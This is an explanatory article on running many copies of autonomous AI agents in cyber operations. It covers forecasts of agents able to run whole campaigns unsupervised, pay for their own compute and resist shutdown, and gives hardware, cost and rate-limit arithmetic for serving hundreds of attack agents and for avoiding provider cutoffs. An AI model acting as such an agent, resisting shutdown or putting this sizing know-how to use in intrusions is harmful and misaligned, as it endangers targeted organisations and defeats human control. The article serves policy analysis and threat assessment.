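# Parallelism and persistence of autonomous AI agents in cyber operations

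## What it means to run many copies of one agent, and to keep them running

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that plans and takes a series of actions toward a goal. In cyber operations, the goal may be to break into a computer network, steal data from it or defend it. Because agents are software, their operator, the person or organisation that launches them, can run many at once, which is called parallelism. The operator can also keep them running for as long as computing power is available. This is usually called persistence, although security specialists also use that word for something else. Both properties matter because attacks on well-maintained networks have so far depended on skilled people, who are few, need sleep and eventually change jobs.

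### What a copy consists of

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. The software around it, called the harness, turns this text into action by repeating a cycle. The harness sends the model the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model returns a request, such as one to list the files on a machine. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model for its next request. The cycle ends when the model signals that it has finished, the budget runs out or somebody stops it.

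The model's weights, the large file of numbers that training produced, do not change during this cycle. Whatever the agent has found out about its target is stored in the record. This is why a second copy costs so little to create. Training a leading model takes months and a great deal of money, but the developer does it only once. Another copy needs only another record and more inference, which is the work of running the trained model to produce output. A human team that wants a second expert has to hire one or spend years teaching one, whereas a second copy has the first one's skill and blind spots from the start.

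A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window, so the harness of a long-running agent has to shorten the record of its work or move parts of it into files. Until the spring of 2026, agents often lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, and that as operations grew longer, models lost track and repeated approaches that had already failed. But because the record is text, it can outlast the copy that wrote it, and a new copy can read it and continue the work.

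### Many targets, one target, or many tries

The simplest way for an operator to use a hundred copies of an agent is to have each one attack a different network. The copies do not need to communicate, and the work done grows roughly in proportion to their number. A Chinese state-sponsored group took a similar approach in 2025, when it used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations.

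Putting all hundred copies on a single network is harder. A coordinator, which may itself be an agent, has to divide the work. The copies also have to avoid interfering with each other (military planners call this deconfliction), since one careless copy can expose the rest. Some work can't be divided, because a later step needs the result of an earlier one.

The operator can also set all the copies the same task from the same starting point and keep whichever result succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. At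 that rate, five independent attempts would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success, and ten would give 97 percent. Assuming independence is generous, though, because copies of one model share its gaps in knowledge. If one copy fails because it lacks some fact, all of them may fail. On a real network, early failures may also alert the defenders. A good score from repeated attempts is also poor evidence that the copies could divide one large job among themselves.

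### Foothold, persistence and doggedness

Security specialists usually use "persistence" to mean an intruder's continuing access to a victim's system, even after a restart or a changed password. A plainer word for this is "foothold." For agents, persistence means that the agent or its task continues over time, through restarts and successor copies. Both differ from doggedness, which is the tendency to keep trying when a task seems blocked.

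These kinds of persistence can occur separately. A foothold can sit unused for a year with no agent present. An agent can run for months on its operator's own servers, probing one network after another, and never gain a foothold. A copy that gives up at the first obstacle is not dogged, even if its operator relaunches it every morning. Writers on the subject often switch between these senses. IAPS means doggedness when it describes models that "persistently search for opportunities". The common term "advanced persistent threat", used mainly for state hacking groups, covers both the foothold and the group's own staying power. RAND, an American research organisation, reported in 2024 that most such threats last for years before anyone discovers them.

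Persistence without judgement wastes an agent's budget, as it did for the older models that kept repeating failed approaches.

### Worms copy themselves, and people adapt

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, onto the early internet. Within a day it had reached thousands of machines, about a tenth of all those connected. Every copy tried the same short list of known weaknesses. Each new copy also checked whether another was already running on the machine and, if so, was meant to withdraw. Because administrators could fake that signal to keep the worm out, Morris programmed it to ignore the result one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies accumulated until the machines became extremely slow. The worm had no way to detect the problem and change the rate.

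A botnet is a collection of infected machines that take orders from an operator. It is a little more flexible than a worm because the operator can send new orders, but the judgement still comes from the operator. Worms and botnets have the advantage of being cheap, because the program is small and the victims' computers run it for free.

Human teams can read an unfamiliar network, change plans and decide that a target is not worth the trouble, but there are never enough good ones. *When AI Runs the Operations*, by IAPS researchers in Just Security, cites the example of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, which Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace studied. Within weeks of the 2022 invasion, Russia had used up its initial technical resources, and its attacks became much less sophisticated and more opportunistic. Large numbers of hackers do not by themselves end the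 shortage. RAND repeats an FBI director's statement implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, yet even the most capable states can carry out only a handful of the most demanding operations.

Agents might combine the worm's ability to copy itself with some of the team's judgement. Copying an agent takes more resources than copying a worm, because each copy needs either the weights, which for large models fill hundreds of gigabytes, or a connection to a machine that holds them. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents showing that the US Army wants autonomous agents to hack its adversaries, under a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. According to a summary of that reporting, Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), the planned software would work almost like a worm, hopping from device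 to device until it found its target. Army Cyber Command did not answer questions about how it would prevent inadvertent damage, a problem Morris also failed to solve with his 1988 worm.

### A scale for the size of an operation

Comparing agents with human attackers requires a measure of what human attackers can do. The usual one is RAND's five levels of operational capacity (OC), first published in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints them in full. Each level describes a single operation and the resources behind it.

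| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
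| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND treats the levels as thresholds on a continuum, so a real group may fall between two of them or move up and down as its priorities change. The levels also depend on more than labour. Attackers at OC4 and above have legal cover and can intercept communications, and those at OC5 also have access that a state has built up over decades. Extra copies of an agent could do the work of more people, perhaps very many more, but they would not provide a government's support. Parallelism ought therefore to help most in moving from OC1 to OC3, where the levels differ mainly in staff, skill and money.

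### The HACCA forecast

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also used OC3 as its threshold in a March 2026 report on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", or HACCAs. It defines a HACCA as an agent that can carry out a whole cyber campaign at OC3 level or above without human supervision. (Just Security's summary sets the threshold somewhat higher, at tens of experienced hackers and at least a million dollars.) The agent must be able to attack well-defended networks over weeks or months, set up and pay for the machines it runs on, coordinate its copies, and resist attempts to shut it down. No agent met that definition when the institute wrote the report.

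The institute guessed that HACCAs might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It based those dates on the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that a model completes half the time. The institute set a target of one month of work, about 192 hours. It then counted the doublings needed to get there from the current horizon and multiplied by the time each doubling had been taking. For software tasks, it started from 6 hours 34 minutes, the result of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and assumed a doubling every seven months. For cyber tasks, it started from AISI's figure of 1 hour 20 minutes from around mid-2025 and assumed a doubling every eight months.

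The institute called this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trends will continue and that the test tasks resemble the work of a campaign, although they leave out long-term secrecy and the coordination of many copies. It also assumes that a one-month horizon is long enough; if the right target were six months, the dates would move to between 2030 and early 2032. Finally, it assumes that succeeding half the time is good enough, although some steps of an intrusion allow only one try. GPT-5.2's horizon fell from over six hours at 50 percent reliability to 55 minutes at 80 percent. The institute also noted that an unreliable agent may be reliable enough where retries take little effort and carry no penalty.

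By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7, and Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend. For software tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements of METR, the nonprofit whose figures the institute had used. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results: models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Using these numbers in the institute's own calculation gives much earlier dates.

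| Kind of task | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings to 192 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, as forecast | 6 h 34 min, December 2025 | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| Software, newer figures | About 40 h, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 2.3 | Mid-2027 |
| Cyber, as forecast | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |
| Cyber, newer doubling time | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 4.7 months | 7.2 | Spring 2028 |

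The last row combines the 4.7 months, which AISI calculated at 80 percent reliability, with a starting point for 50 percent reliability. Its date is probably still too late, given how far the two newer models overshot.

The newer dates depend on time horizons that are themselves uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a forecast by only about four months at the current pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a more serious problem. It showed that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how hard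 it is to go from a week to a month. METR's earlier suite had 228 tasks, and as The Decoder reported, only five of them were 16 hours or longer.

The kind of task matters too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are weak at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Some parts of an intrusion are easy to check, such as whether a password opens an account. But it may not become clear for weeks whether a defender has noticed something and is quietly watching.

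The remaining requirement is a well-defended target. In the spring, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would meet it, because its simulated networks carried no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then built harder networks. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one, Zero Energy, in every completed run, without human help. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier networks and no deliberately planted route in. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But the models ran with their safeguards off, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and, as Thesis9's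 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, no security team was watching.

Later evidence has superseded the numbers behind the forecast, and 2028 to 2030 now looks late for task length, the one thing the forecast measured. The rest of the definition is not yet settled. A five-hour attack on an unwatched network falls far short of a campaign of several months against active defenders, during which the agent must also keep itself running. In April, IAPS still wrote that HACCAs could emerge "by the end of the decade", which seems a reasonable latest date for the full definition and a cautious one for most of its parts.

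A longer horizon does not by itself let one agent do as much work as a team. Ten people working for three months do thirty person-months of work, and an agent with a one-month horizon can do one of them. The other twenty-nine have to come from more copies, or from copies that take over where earlier ones stopped.

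## How many agents a given amount of hardware can run, and how fast

AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The chips' memory determines how many copies of a model fit on them, and their speed determines how quickly the copies can work.

### One set of weights, many contexts

While agents run, GPU memory mainly holds the model's weights, which all copies on the same machines share, and a separate key-value cache for each copy. The cache stores numbers that the model computes for every token it reads, at every layer of the network, and needs again for each later token. Without the cache, the machine would have to process the whole text again at every step.

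For a standard model, *HBF Sucks?* (2026), a study of memory for language models, gives the size of this context memory in bytes as 2 × N × L × H × D × b. N is the number of tokens in the context, L the number of layers, H the number of "heads" in each layer that store keys and values, D the length of each stored list of numbers, and b the bytes per number. The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Everything except N is fixed by the model's design, so the formula reduces to N × k, where k is the number of bytes per token. The number of copies that fit is then

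copies ≈ (M − W − R) ÷ (N × k)

where M is the total memory, W the size of the weights and R whatever the software reserves for itself. The weights are an entry fee of hundreds of gigabytes. After that, each copy costs only its context.

Agents have long contexts because every command and result adds to them. vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used open-source program for running models, described AgentX, a public collection of real coding sessions. The median session had 43 turns, and the median request sent the model 142,000 tokens and got 444 back. The model had already processed more than 96 percent of the input on earlier turns, so a machine that still has the context memory can avoid processing nearly all of it again. Hacking agents work through the same cycle of commands and results, so similar numbers are a reasonable guess for them.

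A copy waiting for a tool to finish still takes up memory. The machine can give that memory to another copy, but *CONCUR* (2026) points out that it must then reload or recompute the waiting copy's entire context when the copy resumes, which takes longer the more work the copy has done. For long waits, this delay hardly matters. A copy with nothing to do until Monday needs only its text record on disk, so an operator can keep many more copies than are running at any one time.

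### Why serving copies together slows each one

To produce one token, a GPU has to read the weights it needs from memory. When it runs a single agent, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic. But once the GPU has read the weights, it can use them to produce the next token for many other agents in little extra time. Software for running models therefore batches the agents and advances them together, one token at a time. Each added agent makes each step slightly longer, because the GPU also has to read that agent's context and do its arithmetic.

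Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* measured the effect for a DeepSeek 4 model on four workstation GPUs.

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 |
| 8 | 258 | 32 |
| 16 | 349 | 22 |
| 32 | 237 | 7 |
| 48 | 324 | 7 |

Sixteen simultaneous requests produced nine times as much output as one, and each still ran at more than half the speed of a request running alone. Beyond sixteen, the GPUs were saturated and extra requests only slowed the others.

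The same trade-off appears on data-centre hardware. *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, reports results for the B300, a recent NVIDIA GPU. One B300 handled about 88,000 tokens per second when each user got 30 tokens per second, but only about 4,400 when each user got 200. These totals include input, most of it reused. An operator can choose the higher speed per user, but in this case that reduced total throughput by 95 percent.

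### A worked example: DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight GPUs

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a Chinese open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. According to the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The model uses only 49 billion of them for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to be in memory. They take up about 865 gigabytes, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. A server with eight B300s has 8 × 288 = 2,304 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 1,439 free.

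The model compresses its context memory heavily, so the standard formula for k does not apply. vLLM calculated from the model's design that a context of about a million tokens takes 9.62 gibibytes, or roughly half that in the number formats used in practice. The smaller figure comes to 4.9 kilobytes per token. A copy with a context of 142,000 tokens would therefore need 0.7 gigabytes, and with nothing held in reserve the server would have room for 1,439 ÷ 0.7, or about 2,060 copies.

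The measured number of agents is far lower. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a server with eight B300 GPUs had room for about 43 million tokens of context, enough for 300 agents at 142,000 tokens each. It ran 384 sessions at once, which nearly filled that space.

A fixed reserve cannot explain the sevenfold gap. SemiAnalysis ran the same test on B200s, which have a third less memory, and found room for 22 million tokens. The B300 server's extra 768 gigabytes therefore held only 21 million more tokens, or about 37 kilobytes per token instead of 4.9. Part of the gap probably comes from extra session snapshots, which the software stores so that later turns and helper agents can resume from them. Better software may close some of the gap, but for now 300 is a much safer estimate than 2,060.

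Agents that fit in memory may still run too slowly to be useful. vLLM ran 256 sessions of the same model on 12 GB300s, a closely related NVIDIA GPU, and nine out of ten users got at least 58 tokens, or more than 40 words, per second. The whole system processed about a million tokens per second. Assuming the median request is typical, this is seven requests per second, or 600,000 agent steps a day, with one step per session about every 37 seconds.

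Other measurements give very different numbers of copies per GPU. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that replays coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve before they become too slow. NVIDIA published results from this test for a new GPU and an older one.

| Model | GPU | Typical context | Tokens per second for each copy | Copies per GPU | Source |
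|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 27,000 | 30 | 57.5 | NVIDIA |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | H200 (older) | 27,000 | 30 | 1.4 | NVIDIA |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 142,000 | 58 | 21 | vLLM |
| MiniMax M3 (428 billion parameters) | B300 | 142,000 | 74 | 12 | vLLM |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | GB300 | 142,000 | 63 | 3 | vLLM |

The difference between the GB300 and the H200 is partly due to memory. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, calculates that eight H200s have about 250 gigabytes left after loading the model. Tuning also contributes, since NVIDIA chose the settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200. Power is unlikely to limit a small operator using the newer chips, because NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt works out to about 16 watts per agent, excluding cooling and networking.

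### The HACCA hardware estimate

The HACCA report from IAPS described a possible first deployment that would run on tens to hundreds of H100s (an earlier NVIDIA GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory) or the equivalent. The agents would run their tools on tens to hundreds of virtual machines, or simulated computers, one for each human-equivalent worker. The institute assumed a model with 1 to 10 trillion parameters.

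The two large open-weight models in the table, at 1.6 and 2.8 trillion parameters, are at the lower end of that range. The developers of the strongest closed models do not publish parameter counts. Hardware measurements cannot show whether an open-weight model could run a whole HACCA campaign.

At four bits per parameter, the weights alone of a model with 1 trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which requires seven H100s. A model with 10 trillion parameters requires 63. At eight bits, those numbers roughly double. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs at least 11 H100s to hold its weights. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company DigitalOcean, so it needs at least 20.

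Assuming one worker per GPU was also reasonable for older chips. NVIDIA reports 1.4 copies for an H200, and an H100 has less memory. On the GB300, the same assumption is too low by a factor of between 3 and almost 60, depending on the model, the context and the speed. A copy may also work more hours than a person, because it can run 168 hours a week and a person usually works about 40. Whether an hour of a copy's work is worth an hour of a skilled person's depends on the task.

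GMI Cloud, another provider, charges $2.00 an hour for an H100 in 2026. At that price, a hundred H100s would cost about $440,000 for three months, and three hundred would cost $1.3 million. An OC3 group, the level of major criminal gangs, has a budget of $1 million, so it could rent the hundred but not the three hundred. Eight B300s, with room for about 300 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, would cost about $75,000 for three months at the retail price SemiAnalysis gives, $4.25 an hour each.

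IAPS expected that only state-level groups would at first be able to run a model of 10 trillion parameters. With newer chips, other groups could afford the hardware. Three servers with eight B300s each could hold such a model at four bits per parameter, with 1.9 terabytes of memory to spare, for about $220,000 over three months. Getting the weights would be harder, because the largest downloadable models are much smaller.

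The institute did expect costs to fall. It cited research that the computing power needed for a given level of ability drops two- to threefold each year, and suggested that deployment costs might fall by a factor of ten to a hundred by the time HACCAs arrived. Several changes in 2026 were faster than that:

- **Model design.** At a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token of its predecessor V3.2 and 10 percent of the context memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model that goes further by sharing context memory between layers and storing most of it in four-bit numbers.
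- **Training.** The official August release of V4 Pro has the same basic structure as the preview, but its score on DeepSWE, a coding test, rose from 12.8 to 62.7. The same hardware can therefore run a much more capable agent.
- **Hardware.** On Kimi K3, SemiAnalysis measured costs of $4.85 per million tokens on H200s and $0.054 on GB300s, as its *Kimi K3 2.8T* comparison shows. The H200s could serve only about one session at a time.
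- **Software.** Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, reported a hundredfold gain in performance within 26 days. Much of a gain that fast must come from fixing poor early software, so it will not repeat every month.

These gains overlap, so multiplying them together would exaggerate the trend. They also go mainly to operators who can get new chips. IAPS's estimate is still fairly accurate for someone with a hundred old H100s.

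### Owned hardware and rented access

Most users of AI models send requests to the developer or another provider and pay by the token, rather than running the model on their own hardware. vLLM compared the two arrangements by pricing the work of its 256 DeepSeek sessions at the rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The hardware cost $28 an hour to own and run, while the same number of tokens would have cost $2,926 an hour. Per session, that is 11 cents an hour against about $11.40. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack on Zero Energy works out close to the higher figure, at a little over $9 an hour.

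That comparison is between a weaker model on owned hardware and a stronger one on rented access. Kimi K3 allows a fairer comparison because it is available both ways. GMI Cloud lists it at $3 per million input tokens, $15 for output and $0.30 for reused input, each exactly 60 percent of the Opus 5 rate. At those prices, the work that vLLM measured on Kimi K3 would cost about $323 an hour through rented access, still almost nine times the $37 an hour for owned hardware.

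Renting hardware is cheaper than paying by the token only for an operator who keeps the hardware busy. Eight rented B300s cost $34 an hour whether they serve 300 copies or none, which is about the cost of running three copies of Opus 5 for an hour at $11.40 each. An operator who needs two copies, or a thousand for one afternoon, is better off paying by the token. How much an operator should spend also depends on the cost per successful attack, which depends on how often attacks work.

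Providers that rent out access to models set rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens an account can use per minute, and often quotas over longer periods. Paying more does not always remove these limits. A copy that sends 142,000 tokens every 37 seconds uses about 230,000 tokens a minute, so an account with an illustrative limit of 10 million tokens a minute could support 43 such copies. If the provider did not count reused input, the same limit would allow more than a thousand.

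A provider can also close the account, which stops every copy that depends on it at once. IAPS called rented access a single point of failure for this reason, and thought a mixture of owned and rented resources more likely. GPU rental companies can also end a contract. A provider can't cut off hardware that the operator owns, but an individual can afford much less of it. Netlas' *Desktop AI Supercomputers and Automated Cyberattacks* describes a $4,699 desktop machine that runs models of up to 200 billion parameters, an eighth of the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Provider limits also don't affect stolen computing power, as *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* notes of a test worm that ran its model on stolen machines. However, the size of large models' weights is an obstacle inside a victim's network.

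### Time spent generating and time spent waiting

Ten people working for three months put in about 5,200 hours. The 256 copies in vLLM's test put in as many hours in less than a day, but they could not finish the campaign in that time because many of its steps must happen in order.

The time for one step is roughly

step time = time to first token + (output tokens ÷ speed) + waiting time

The first two parts depend on the operator's hardware. At 58 tokens per second, the median output of 444 tokens takes 7.6 seconds. The waiting time depends on the tools and the target's system. It is short for coding agents, for which Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* uses delays of up to 5 seconds, with a median of about one. An intruder may wait much longer for a scan of a large network to finish or for an employee to log in on Monday morning.

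Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Ignoring the time to first token, the task takes 2.4 hours if each step includes a one-second wait for the target. At 423 tokens per second, the fastest single-user speed in SemiAnalysis's Kimi K3 results, it would take 34 minutes. If the wait is a minute per step, the same speedup only shortens the task from 18.8 hours to 17, because faster chips don't make the target's server respond sooner.

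Speed also becomes expensive well before that maximum. Kimi K3's cost per token on GB300s quadrupled as speed rose from 107 to 318 tokens per second per user. An attacker trying to stay unnoticed may have to work slowly anyway, and then has no use for the extra speed.

Running more copies can even lengthen the waits, because copies that depend on the same server slow it down for one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents overloaded a server that supplied them with software packages.

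### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that cannot be divided limits how much faster extra processors can make it. If p is the share of the work that can be divided, and n copies share that part equally, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

If a job would take one copy 200 hours and 90 percent of it can be divided, the other 20 hours of work must still be done in sequence. Ten copies finish the divisible part in 18 hours, for a total of 38. A hundred copies finish it in 1.8 hours, for a total of 21.8, which is 9.2 times faster than one copy. Going from ten copies to a hundred saves only about 16 hours, and adding more copies cannot bring the total below 20.

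| Share that can be divided | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

The result depends heavily on p, which varies between intrusions and within a single one. Copies of an agent can search a thousand files on a hundred machines in parallel. But if machine B is reachable only through machine A, and A requires a password the agent hasn't found yet, extra copies can help look for the password, but the agent must still find it before entering A and enter A before reaching B.

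Amdahl's law also overstates the speedup when copies share hardware, because it assumes that every copy runs at full speed. In Helix's test, sixteen requests produced 8.9 times the output of one. For a job that is 90 percent divisible, the law gives a speedup of 6.4 with sixteen copies, but only 5.0 with 8.9 in place of 16. The speedup falls further if the copies duplicate work or spend time coordinating.

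Waiting is less of a problem when copies work on separate jobs. If each of a hundred copies attacks a different network, each attack takes as long as it would alone, and the GPUs can serve the other copies while one waits for its target to respond.

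## When it pays to attack more targets

A criminal who has each copy of an agent attack a different network profits only if the successful attacks bring in more than all the attempts cost.

### Cost per success

If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an operator needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. Therefore

cost per success = c ÷ p

Suppose a team of human hackers spends $20,000 of labour on each target and gets into half of them. Each success costs $40,000. If an agent costs $20 per target and gets into only 2 percent of them, each success costs $1,000, one-fortieth as much.

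Attacking pays when p × b is greater than c, where b is the revenue from a successful attack. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) restates this condition for defenders, who make attacks unprofitable only if they block a share greater than 1 − c/b. If a successful attack brings in $50,000, defenders have to block more than 60 percent of the human team's attempts and more than 99.96 percent of the $20 agent's.

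With a 2 percent chance of success per attempt, an operator needs 50 attempts on average, but 13 percent of operators would still have nothing after 100. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, argues that the important question is therefore how many attempts an operator can afford. More attempts don't help, however, if a necessary step is impossible. The post's example is a government test from July 2026, in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit (a working method of using a flaw) in none of 41 tries, while leading closed models managed 20. That result doesn't rule out a small chance of success, because a model with a 1 percent chance per try would also fail all 41 about two times out of three. At $20 a try, such a model would cost only $2,000 per success on average.

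Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically, illustrate this calculation well because an exploit yields money directly. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts in a simulation. The runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 each, and produced two exploits, for a success rate of 0.07 percent and a cost of $1,738 per success. The exploits would have brought in an average of $1,847 each, for a profit of $109 each. If the agent had missed either one, the search would have lost money.

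These figures are already old. The same researchers found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit had fallen by 70 percent over four generations of Claude models. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos Preview outperformed every other model tested on an updated version of the researchers' benchmark.

Counting only the attempt that worked makes attacks look far cheaper than they are. When Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. But *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) points out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings, so the cost per success was a few hundred dollars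 if those are counted, or almost $20,000 if only the 27-year-old flaw is.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

A fuller estimate of the profit from attacking n targets is

profit = n × [p × (b − h) − c] − F − A

Here h is the cost of handling each success, F the fixed cost of preparing the operation and A the expected cost of being caught. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), which models attacks on mobile networks, also subtracts F and A from the attacker's payoff.

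If each success by the $20 agent brings in $5,000 and costs $2,000 to handle, the operator earns an average profit of $40 per target attacked. At that rate, the operator has to attack 500 targets to recover $20,000 in preparation costs. If the price of an attempt falls to $2, the average profit per target rises only to $58. Handling successes then accounts for $40 of the $42 spent on each target, so making attempts even cheaper would add little profit.

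The first step in handling a success is checking that it is real. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a contest on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent system called ARTEMIS did better than nine of ten human professionals, but 18 percent of the flaws it reported were not valid.

Finding the valuable parts of stolen data also takes work. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, compared ways of doing this on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A conventional tool processed them for $1.50 and found about 300 passwords, but nearly a third of its results were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with under 5 percent wrong, but even the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. Finding material for blackmail, such as an executive's affair,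 required a stronger model, which would have cost several thousand dollars for the whole collection. The operator then has to turn the information into money, for instance by negotiating a ransom and laundering the payment.

The cost of being caught depends on the target and the attacker. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that an attack on a central, well-defended system invites investigation and retaliation. A criminal who wants to maximise profit therefore has reason to spread attacks across softer targets, whereas a state preparing to disrupt an enemy may hardly care about cost. Cheaper inference does not reduce the cost of being caught. Attacking more targets may increase it, because copies of the same agent are likely to leave similar traces that would help investigators link the attacks.

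### Why attackers ignored small targets

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues also give a simple model of the choice between large and small targets:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

The last term is largely fixed because an attacker has to understand a program, find a flaw and write an exploit whether the program has a thousand users or a million. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. The table uses invented costs and assumes a profit of $1 per user.

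| Program | Users | Cost of the exploit | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, attacked by people | 10,000,000 | $500,000 | $9,500,000 |
| Obscure, attacked by people | 10,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |
| Obscure, attacked by agents | 10,000 | $500 | $9,500 |

Agents make the obscure program worth attacking, although the operator would need a thousand programs like it to match the popular one.

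To find out how close this was to happening, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per serious one, not counting the manual checking. They concluded that this attack, like the others they tested, was still too expensive for so few potential victims, but that falling prices would change that.

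Models could also increase the profit per victim. Until now, attackers have had to choose between a generic attack on many victims and a tailored attack on a few, because studying each victim took too much human work. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, works the same way on everyone. A model that reads the stolen files can look for whatever each victim would pay most to protect.

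The 2025 paper's assumption that models are poor at finding new flaws in popular software is already out of date. The paper expected models to have their main effect on obscure programs, but less than a year later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit new flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The rewards for attacking popular software remain very large. According to lucavauda, the exploit buyer Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone. Cheap attempts therefore make small targets worth attacking without giving attackers any reason to leave large ones alone.

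### Attacker scarcity

In the invented example, an organisation is likewise worth attacking only if it yields more than c/p + h. That threshold is $42,000 for the human team and $3,000 for the agent. Every organisation worth between $3,000 and $42,000 to an attacker becomes a possible target, even if its defences and data have not changed.

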